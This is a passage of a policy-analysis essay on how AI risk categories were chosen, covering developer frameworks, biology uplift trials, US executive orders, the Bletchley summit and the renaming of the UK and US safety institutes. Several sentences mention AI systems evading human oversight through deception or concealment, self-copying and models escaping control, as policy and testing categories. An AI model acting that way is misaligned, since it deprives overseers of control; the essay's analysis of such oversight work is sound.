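One explanation is that governments already had treaties and departments for some of these dangers, though this does not explain why nuclear weapons received less attention than biology. The Seoul ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution after their sentence on weapons, but no treaty in their paragraph on AI systems evading human oversight. The memorandum could likewise assign work to departments with laboratories and security clearances. But nuclear weapons also have treaties and inspectors, and in the United States a department with its own nuclear laboratories, so they should have come first if existing institutions had decided the matter.

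The explanation that experts were available has better support, because OpenAI gave it as a reason. In 2023 it wrote that separate categories would let it use "domain-specific talent" to build tests and safeguards for each. It also acknowledged grouping some risks for "operational efficiencies" and wanting a fairly compact list. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months before Amodei's testimony. Still, OpenAI was explaining how it divided up its list, which is a slightly different matter from why it left off other dangers, such as discrimination, for which experts were also available.

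The evidence is strongest for the explanation that developers chose dangers they could test. Shevlane and colleagues excluded structural risks on this ground, and OpenAI later made it a formal requirement. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure capabilities that closely track that harm.
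3. The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. It would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

A danger that fails to meet the criteria can still become a research category, which means it gets more study but no threshold of its own. Shevlane and colleagues noted that developers already had tests for gender and racial bias, so measurement doesn't explain why bias was left out. Bias more plausibly fails the third and fifth criteria, because discrimination usually builds up over many separate decisions and courts can compensate some of its victims. The threshold for severity is a choice about values that no test result could have settled.

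Misuse may also have become a default category partly because the culprit is someone outside the developer. Amodei warned that bad actors could steal a model, build one or adapt an open-source one, and his first recommendation was to secure the supply of chips and models. Such measures fall partly on foreign rivals and on companies that release their models openly. But he also suggested that Congress require safety tests, and accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, presumably including Anthropic's own. Anthropic and OpenAI also included autonomy in their frameworks, although a developer could hardly blame an outsider if its own model escaped. The explanation remains an inference, because none of these documents shows a company choosing misuse in order to shift blame.

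The claim that both American parties could agree on biology rests mainly on one hearing. Five senators attended, three Democrats and two Republicans, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, Reuters) reported that members of both parties were alarmed, but it quotes the Republican Josh Hawley only as wanting safeguards to make AI "actually good for the American people", which could as easily be about jobs. Better evidence of agreement came after the presidency changed parties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites the White House in 2025, by then under Donald Trump, among those treating AI-driven biological risk as one of the most important to study.

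People in the field also copied each other. Anthropic thanked Paul Christiano's group, ARC Evals, for substantial advice, and Christiano was an author of the May 2023 paper. OpenAI presented its first framework as part of meeting the White House commitments, and in 2025 it took its criteria partly from Meta. So the table above shows something closer to one judgement passed around a small community than nine separate assessments of the danger. Agreement between the documents is therefore weak evidence that the judgement was right, though the copying doesn't make it wrong.

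### Nuclear and radiological risk

The label CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but developers did most of their work on one of the four. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that biological and chemical risks particularly called for drastic action because the materials were less of an obstacle. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risk to a research category. It explained that much of the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

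Only one of the two reasons for leaving nuclear misuse out of the default categories suggests that AI adds less danger there. If materials are the main obstacle to building a weapon, a chatbot's advice helps less. The classification of nuclear knowledge shows only that a private company can't test for the danger properly. The agencies that could do so work largely in secret, which also makes it hard to know how much testing of AI models for nuclear risk has been done.

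Radiological risk received less attention than nuclear risk under this arrangement. OpenAI's explanation is mostly about nuclear weapons, which it prioritized in its research because they would do more harm. Two years after the White House commitments named radiological weapons, OpenAI had no capability threshold for them, although it still trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons.

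Chemistry similarly received less attention than biology within the category they share. OpenAI promised safeguards against both, but prioritized biological tests and used them to judge the whole category because a biological attack could be worse. A model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology might therefore pass the tests.

### What the uplift studies found

Amodei based his warning on Anthropic's own research, which found that 2023 models could fill in some difficult steps towards a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that models two to three years later might fill in all of them. Uplift studies can test such claims by comparing people who have an AI system's help with people who don't.

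RAND and OpenAI each published such a study in early 2024, when the leading models were much weaker. Participants worked on paper, planning or looking up information, and neither study found a statistically significant gain from the model. In its article on the October 2024 memorandum, RAND still described the help AI tools could give an attacker as marginal.

The largest public trial of practical laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, two years after the testimony. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process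 of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no protocols or training on the equipment, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates gives the uplift:

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

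The ratio was below 1, meaning the AI group did slightly worse on this measure. But the estimate is very uncertain because there were only nine successes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The most promising result was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the comparison group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later pooled analysis estimated the uplift for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after low completion rates had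 weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less trust than the main result.

The participants' experience suggests what went wrong. Models often gave incorrect answers in the task that required genetic analysis, and people in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it had helped them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

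Leading models had already beaten experts on written tests of biology. These tests helped make biology an attractive category because a developer can run them quickly on every new model. But they don't measure whether a beginner can do the work in a laboratory, and the trial suggests that high scores had overstated how much practical help models could give in 2025. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those it tested.

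Some developers added biological safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. The trial couldn't rule this out either, so it doesn't contradict their decision. Its result was compatible with more than double the success rate, which is not reassuring when the possible harm is a pandemic. The developers were applying a precautionary rule, under which doubt is enough to require action.

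Developers openly gave biology priority before the evidence supported it. When Anthropic made bioweapons its first priority, it classed its then-current model, Claude 2, as posing no significant risk of catastrophe. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe biological or cyber risks. Preparing early makes sense, since a test that works only after an attack is of little use, but the same argument applies to any forecast catastrophe, including the loss of control that Amodei thought too abstract for lawmakers. Biology had a dated forecast and specialists who could start work at once, which I think explains its priority better than the test results do.

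### Cyber evidence arrived later and faster

The cyber category also began as a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI systems already helped people write and debug code, and that the same skills could be used to find security flaws. They added that defenders might gain more than attackers if defenders found and repaired the flaws first. OpenAI called its first thresholds for every category, including cyber, "speculative".

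Cyber capability is much easier to test directly than biological capability. Researchers can put a model in a simulated computer network and watch whether it breaks in, without recruiting novices or spending eight weeks in a laboratory. The simulation may lack the active defenders of a real network, but it is closer to the harm than a written biology test.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyber-attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on strongly defended targets when given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

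In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to the model's system card. About seven months later, in September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* and limited access to the full cyber capabilities. These are the company's own classifications, and a developer may have commercial reasons to advertise a powerful model. But if OpenAI judged its models correctly, the safeguards for cyber followed the evidence more closely than those for biology, even though developers had named both categories in advance.

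## How did the 2023 US executive order and the Bletchley summit divide present harms from catastrophic risks?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave more than 50 federal bodies instructions on AI. Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The two governments had much the same evidence about the same models. Biden's order covered both catastrophic risks and present harms, but its instructions on catastrophic risks were mostly firmer. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, focused the summit on catastrophic risks and left present harms to other meetings.

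### Firm orders on security

The order's central term was *dual-use foundation model*. Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), this is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to be so. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

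- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop, obtain or use CBRN weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for powerful cyber-attacks
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment

These were only examples, so other dangers could also count. A developer couldn't escape the definition by adding safeguards to the model.

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of such models report to the government. Developers had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$.

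Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order set the line at a theoretical capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second, at which a cluster would reach the main threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 11.6 days. A real training run would take longer, because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum throughout.

Biology therefore had a threshold a thousand times lower than everything else. This was an exception to the order's own logic, because its definition covers general-purpose models, while a model trained mainly on biological sequences is usually a specialist's tool. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank called the order broad and sprawling and named biosecurity as one of the few issues on which it was specific.

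Biden's officials separated the two kinds of risk in the list of tests that developers had to report. Until NIST issued its own guidance, the order required developers to report results in four of the five areas from the July 2023 company commitments: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools and self-copying. It left out the fifth, societal risks such as bias, so a developer did not have to report that its model marked down job applicants with foreign names. NIST could have restored these risks later, because the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs.

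### Softer orders on civil rights, workers and consumers

The order covers bias elsewhere, and has separate parts on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. These parts gave the health department 180 days to publish a plan for automated decisions about public benefits, including ways for people to appeal to a human. They gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI.

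Many of the order's other provisions are less binding. The Labor Department had to write best practices for employers, and other agencies would then "consider" encouraging their use. Biden only encouraged the regulators of mortgages and consumer finance to consider making lenders check their models for bias.

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) went through the order line by line. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counts 150 separate requirements, 72 per cent of them with a fixed deadline. The share varied a good deal between the parts:

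| Part of the order | Requirements with a deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 90% | Make developers report on their models, within 90 days |
| Civil rights | 64% | Publish guidance on tenant screening, within 180 days |
| Workers | 50% | Consider encouraging the use of best practices, no date |
| Privacy | 50% | Evaluate how agencies buy personal data, no date |

The Stanford researchers had found that agencies carried out requirements in earlier AI orders at a considerably higher rate when those requirements had deadlines. But the percentages for the smaller parts are based on few requirements. Three of the nine parts held about two thirds of the requirements, and the others averaged about eight each. One more deadline would have changed the figure for workers by more than ten points.

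The softer wording on discrimination may reflect the limits of Biden's power rather than less concern about the problem. Presidents have limited power over independent regulators, and the order's definition of "agency" leaves them out, so he could only encourage them. He had no general power over AI developers either, so he used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national defence, to make them report. To make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, he relied on a national emergency over cyber-attacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. He could use both powers because the order classed the danger as a security matter. Demanding the results of bias tests would have been much harder to justify under either. The risk category thus determined which laws the president could use, which is probably the clearest practical effect of a category in the order.

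Biden was also precise about present harms where he did have authority. He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, 150 days to write rules for the government's own use of AI. For systems that affect people's rights or safety, the order called for minimum safeguards and suggested several, such as checking for discrimination, telling people that an agency was using AI, and letting a human reconsider a decision.

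### What agencies carried out

Ninety days after the executive order, the White House claimed that agencies had completed all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI (2024) could confirm that 11 were complete and eight were under way, but found no firm evidence for the other two. By day 180, the White House claimed that 69 requirements were complete, and Stanford HAI's researchers confirmed 49 of them, or 71 per cent (*Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*).

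The reporting rule for developers was one of the rules that Stanford HAI could only mark as under way. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had announced that her department was using the Defense Production Act, but the department didn't disclose which companies had to comply or what they had sent. The researchers also couldn't find evidence for some claims, including one about a new transport working group.

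Agencies did best on the hiring rules. *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it checked. Outsiders can easily see whether an agency has appointed a chief AI officer, but they can't see a confidential report about a model. Counts of implemented requirements therefore cannot show whether the security part of the order went further in practice than the parts on civil rights or workers.

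### How Britain chose its scope

The UK government set out its plan for the summit in *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*. The paper defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. But it limited the summit to two kinds of risk from frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. These were misuse, for example by a "bad actor" planning a biological or cyber-attack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

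Officials added that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation. They considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. The international processes were those of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7 (the Hiroshima Process). Britain would continue its domestic work under a white paper on AI regulation.

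Critics had challenged this choice before the summit began. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, argued that "AI safety" had no settled meaning. They listed four kinds of harm that it could reasonably cover:

- accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars or discrimination by a tool that sifts job applications
- malicious uses
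- harm in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions for the people who prepare training data
- structural harm, such as market power in the hands of a few companies

They warned that a definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international rules, and pointed out that there was no agreed way to tell which models counted as "frontier". They also thought the choice between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks "need not be a zero-sum game", since testing before release and clearer accountability for developers would help with many kinds of harm.

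On the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organisations wrote to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group organised the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In the passage that UNI Global Union reproduced, they objected to speculation about "remote" existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Damini Satija of Amnesty International complained that Sunak had praised AI tools for catching benefit cheats a week earlier without mentioning research which found that such tools discriminate.

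The organisers gave several reasons for the narrow scope and short guest list. The scope paper promised a "small and focused discussion" with about 100 participants. According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, blamed the small venue. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that nobody had yet done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, Marsh, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, countered that plenty of well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, already worked on catastrophic risk. He thought a government should counterbalance interests that already have money and attention.

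By CSIS's count, nine governments at Bletchley did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Britain therefore had a good reason to hold a new meeting about frontier AI. But this also weakens its defence of leaving bias and misinformation to other forums, because the nine governments were outside three of the four it had named.

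### The discussions at Bletchley

The Bletchley discussions covered more than the scope paper had set out. CSIS describes four subjects: misuse, unexpected abilities in new models, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The last included bias, lost jobs, inequality and disinformation, which officials had meant to leave to others.

Frank thought that agreement on biological weapons should be fairly easy, because every country at the summit had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Cyber misuse was more delicate. The discussion seemed to cover only criminals and other non-state groups, whereas officials in Washington worried at least as much about China. Britain had worked hard to get China to attend, and a session on state hacking could have led to an argument between guests. "Misuse" therefore had a narrower meaning at Bletchley than it ordinarily does, more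 because of diplomacy than because of the size of the danger.

Delegates were also less worried about loss of control than the scope paper might suggest. They considered existing systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk, and agreed to work out which decisions people should never hand to an AI system. They seemed fairly confident that testing and more openness towards governments could manage unexpected abilities.

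The best-known criticism of the summit's scope came from one of Sunak's guests, the American vice-president Kamala Harris, in a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day. According to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023), she accepted that AI might produce cyber-attacks on a new scale or bioweapons that could endanger millions, and noted that people often call these threats existential. She then applied the same word to present harms. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her other examples in *US Vice President Harris to call for action on threats from AI* (2023) were women whose abusive partners threaten them with explicit fake photographs, and voters who can no longer tell fact from fiction.

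Harris took a label that already commanded attention and tried to extend it to problems the summit had left out, which is roughly what Schattschneider meant by a fight over the definition of the alternatives. She didn't deny that the catastrophic risks were real or say that the summit should have ignored them. Sunak still welcomed her speech, telling her it was "incredibly significant" (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023).

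### Three camps

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the Bletchley summit. His *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where he teaches, describes a polite but fundamental disagreement between three camps.

The "doomers" feared that humanity was building something cleverer than itself and might not survive. Martin's example is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The "optimists" liked the technology and played down its dangers. Meta sent two of them, its chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister. Martin put himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a set of useful technologies with many separate problems, some of them serious. This camp holds that there is "no single such thing as AI safety", because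 managing job losses has little in common with keeping humans in control of weapons.

Martin expected even the optimists to accept some monitoring of existential risk, and he saw the argument as one about "the balance of finite effort". As evidence, he cited his own field, where governments ten or twenty years earlier had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came. He believes the warnings drew effort away from ordinary software flaws that criminals and spies exploited every day. This is a single precedent from someone who takes a side in the dispute, and a forecast that failed for computer networks in 2010 might still come true for AI.

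Martin's map also has no separate camp for the people who signed the open letter, although he includes bias and disinformation among the problems that securo-pragmatists would tackle. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of three manifestos does include such a camp. The guest list probably explains the difference, since most of the campaign groups in town met separately at the British Library.

### What came of the two decisions

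The summit's main results reflected its focus on frontier risks. Companies agreed to let governments help test models before release, and Britain turned its task force on frontier models into the AI Safety Institute. The task force was already at work in September, so some of the staff and money were in place before the summit. Bletchley confirmed Britain's existing focus on frontier risks and gave it international backing.

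The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. Its 2025 edition covered bias, so the summit's narrow scope evidently didn't limit the report's scientists.

Raimondo announced the American institute on the first day of the summit, but she described its job as carrying out Biden's order. Stanford HAI quotes her as saying that its testing facilities would help researchers "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts", which could cover both catastrophic risks and present harms. In practice, the institute was closely linked to its British counterpart and to the security part of the order, which was the part that had the deadlines.

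The order's strongest result on present harms was M-24-10, the rules that OMB issued for federal agencies in March 2024. An agency that used AI in a way likely to affect people's rights had to put safeguards in place by December or, unless it had a waiver or an extension, stop using the system. A federal department with a fraud detector like the ones that Amnesty criticised would have had to check it for discrimination, tell the people it affected and let them appeal to a human. No developer of a frontier model faced binding duties with a deadline over loss of control. However, the rules applied only to federal agencies, so a private insurer or landlord could ignore them.

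### What survived the order's revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. No new assessment of AI's risks had prompted the decision, so it helps show what each part of the order depended on to survive.

Revoking the order couldn't undo finished work, such as guidelines NIST had already published. The American AI Safety Institute also survived, because the Commerce Department had set it up within NIST and the order had never mentioned it. The institute later changed its name and stated purpose.

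Within three months, OMB replaced its guidance for federal agencies with two new memoranda meant to speed up the government's use and purchase of AI, according to GAO. The one on use, M-25-21, merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff to oversee them, and offer people a way to appeal. M-25-21 dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

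The new administration was openly hostile to the term "algorithmic discrimination". In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, which criticises a Colorado law against such discrimination on the ground that it might force models to produce false results (Federal Register, 2025). People refused a benefit by a federal algorithm could still appeal, but the agency was no longer specifically instructed to check whether the algorithm refused people of their race more often.

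Security testing returned later, on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals almost entirely with cyber risk. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences.

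| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named for frontier models | CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks, evading control | Cyber-attacks |
| Which models are covered | Those above a published compute threshold, at first | Those above a classified capability threshold |
| What developers must do | Report to Commerce | Nothing; access is voluntary |
| Who judges the model | Developers test it and report the results | The NSA |
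| Civil rights, workers, consumers | Separate parts | None |

Biological misuse was the most precisely defined category in 2023 and had its own threshold, but the 2026 scheme omits it. Some of that work continues in NIST's consortium, which still has a group on chemical and biological security. The 2026 definition also omits the danger of models evading control. It retains cyber misuse, which is consistent with test results that by 2026 provided stronger evidence of risk for cyber than for biology.

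The reporting duty ended with the order, even though it had an exact threshold, a deadline and a strong legal basis. It was also the part that burdened developers most, and Stanford HAI had recorded resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. The vaguer aim of managing the government's own AI lasted, perhaps because any administration that wants agencies to use more AI also needs to stop it from failing in public. The change of government explains the date of the revocation and the loss of the discrimination duties better than risk categories do. The categories explain more about what came back, since an administration that disliked regulation could still accept tests related to foreign and criminal hackers as a matter of national security.

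Biden's 2023 order urged regulators to use their full powers to protect consumers from fraud. The 2026 order treats fraud more narrowly, directing prosecutors to prioritize crimes involving AI, including fraud, only when someone breaks into a computer. Cloning a grandson's voice to trick his grandmother into sending money is still illegal, but the 2026 order does not prioritize such cases.

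## What changed when government institutes dropped "safety" from their names?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Less than four months later, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No law fixed the tasks of either body, so each government could change the name and mandate in one announcement, and both did. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the new name from that of the new mandate.

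Four months before the first name change, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) reported in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that both institutes already mainly tested advanced models for dangers such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. They also recorded complaints from analysts that the institutes might neglect fairness and bias, and that they might neglect innovation and national competitiveness. The American renaming addressed the complaint about innovation, but neither government acted on the one about bias.

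### Britain's change to "security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology is inconsistent about how much would change. It calls the announcement a "reset", but in it Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

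Ten days later Kyle told MPs that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He added that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This was hard to reconcile with the previous government's promise. In 2023 Rishi Sunak had said that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

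| | AI Safety Institute, to February 2025 | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | All risks, from bias to the most extreme | Serious risks "with security implications"; not bias or free speech |
| Areas of work | Crime and security, effects on society, autonomous AI, safeguards | Cyber and criminal misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence, resilience of society |
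| Budget | £100 million, to last until 2030 | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 |
| Staff | Dozens of researchers | More than 100 technical staff |
| Partners | AI developers, the American institute | The same, plus a joint team with the Home Office and closer links with defence and intelligence bodies |
| Publications | Results of tests, some of them joint with the American institute | Results of tests, a report on trends in frontier AI, studies of persuasion |

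Every area that The Independent listed before the change has a counterpart in the institute's current list. The old heading "wider societal impacts" seems to have been split into human influence and societal resilience. Kyle named only two subjects as removed, bias and free speech. It is less clear how much work on bias the staff had been doing by then, since Kyle had an interest in saying that it was never central and his critics in saying the opposite.

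Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. These crimes already have many victims, so the new name did not simply move the institute from present harms to catastrophic ones. The harms on Kyle's list all involve criminals, so in Deborah Stone's terms they have an intentional cause. A recruitment tool that marks down women usually has an inadvertent cause, and it therefore fell outside "security" however many people it affected.

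Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the announcement's explicit exclusion of bias. He thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had once promised to tackle through the institute. Kyle pointed to other programmes in his department. Birtwistle also warned that scandals over biased systems, like those already seen in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, could turn the public against AI.

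Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute in New York, was more worried about military uses of AI than about bias. She took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, announced in the press release, as a sign that the government was turning towards such uses. She welcomed the prospect of testing military AI systems for security flaws, but feared that the institute would approve them after superficial checks "under the banner of security". Her evidence for a change of direction is a little weaker than it looked at the time. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "continue" to work with partners across government, and described its collaboration with the defence laboratory in the present tense, so the renaming may have publicised a relationship that already existed.

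### Alignment research under the security label

Research on how AI systems themselves behave grew after the name change, which suggests that "security" didn't mean only terrorists, hackers and fraudsters. The February press release didn't mention loss of control, but Kyle's statement to Parliament ten days later did, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

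The institute offered money for this work within months. The £5 million Challenge Fund, its first grant programme under the new name, offered up to £200,000 per project. Hogarth named human oversight of autonomous systems as one of the fund's subjects, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. The project started with more than £15 million. By the time it announced its first grants, the total had reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

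More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought funding in the first round, and 60 received it. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain an AI system, including what it should remember about its users. A Stanford team is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. None of these three projects is about criminal use of AI.

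The £27 million is better evidence of what the institute wanted to do than of what the government was willing to pay for, because it comes from a coalition that includes the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Microsoft and several charities. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic now help to fund a programme run by the institute that tests their models, which is close to what Khlaaf wanted to avoid when she asked for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

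The institute's own budget is weaker evidence of what the new name changed. The government's spending review in June 2025 gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Detailed plans from the technology department, DSIT (2025), spread this over four years from April 2026, at £60 million a year. That is 9 per cent less than the £66 million for 2025/26, even before inflation, and according to a footnote the money is meant "to maintain current operations". The £240 million total is still much more than the £100 million in the 2024 account by Araujo and colleagues, but that figure seems to go back to the sum the government promised its original AI taskforce in 2023, so the institute could have outgrown it without a change of name.

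After Kyle renamed the institute, its staff still studied loss of control and told ministers about it, as the institute's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 showed.

### America's "demonstrable risks"

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was more combative than Kyle. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, help to write voluntary standards and test models under voluntary agreements. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a kind of task that no British minister had given the AI Security Institute.

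The renamed US institute would still concentrate its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", the categories its predecessor had used. In November 2024, under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute had set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. TRAINS continued after the renaming, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies belonged to it.

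Lutnick listed biological risk among his examples of "demonstrable" risks, which is an odd description because developers had prioritized it based on a forecast. The word probably did more to exclude loss of control, which he did not list. His statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but only as something to look for in the systems of America's adversaries.

| | US AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | CAISI |
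|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test and study risks, develop guidelines | Serve industry, test for "demonstrable risks", assess foreign models, oppose foreign regulation |
| Security tests | Nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological, cyber, infrastructure, military | Cyber, chemical, biological |
| Budget | $10 million | $10 million a year, plus a loan worth about $5 million in 2026 |
| Staff | About a dozen | Less than a third of the British institute's |
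| Partners | Federal agencies, the British institute, AI developers | The same, with renegotiated agreements |
| Publications | Draft guidelines, joint tests of models before release | Reports on Chinese models, research on AI agents; no new model reports after June 2026 |

Foreign models were the largest addition to the testing programme. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models among CAISI's main activities. One of the resulting publications, about the Chinese company DeepSeek, is titled "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP [Chinese Communist Party] Narratives". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such tests. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. The American government was still interested in whether chatbots slant their answers about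 politics, but it now classified the problem as foreign influence, and it assigned staff and published findings under that heading.

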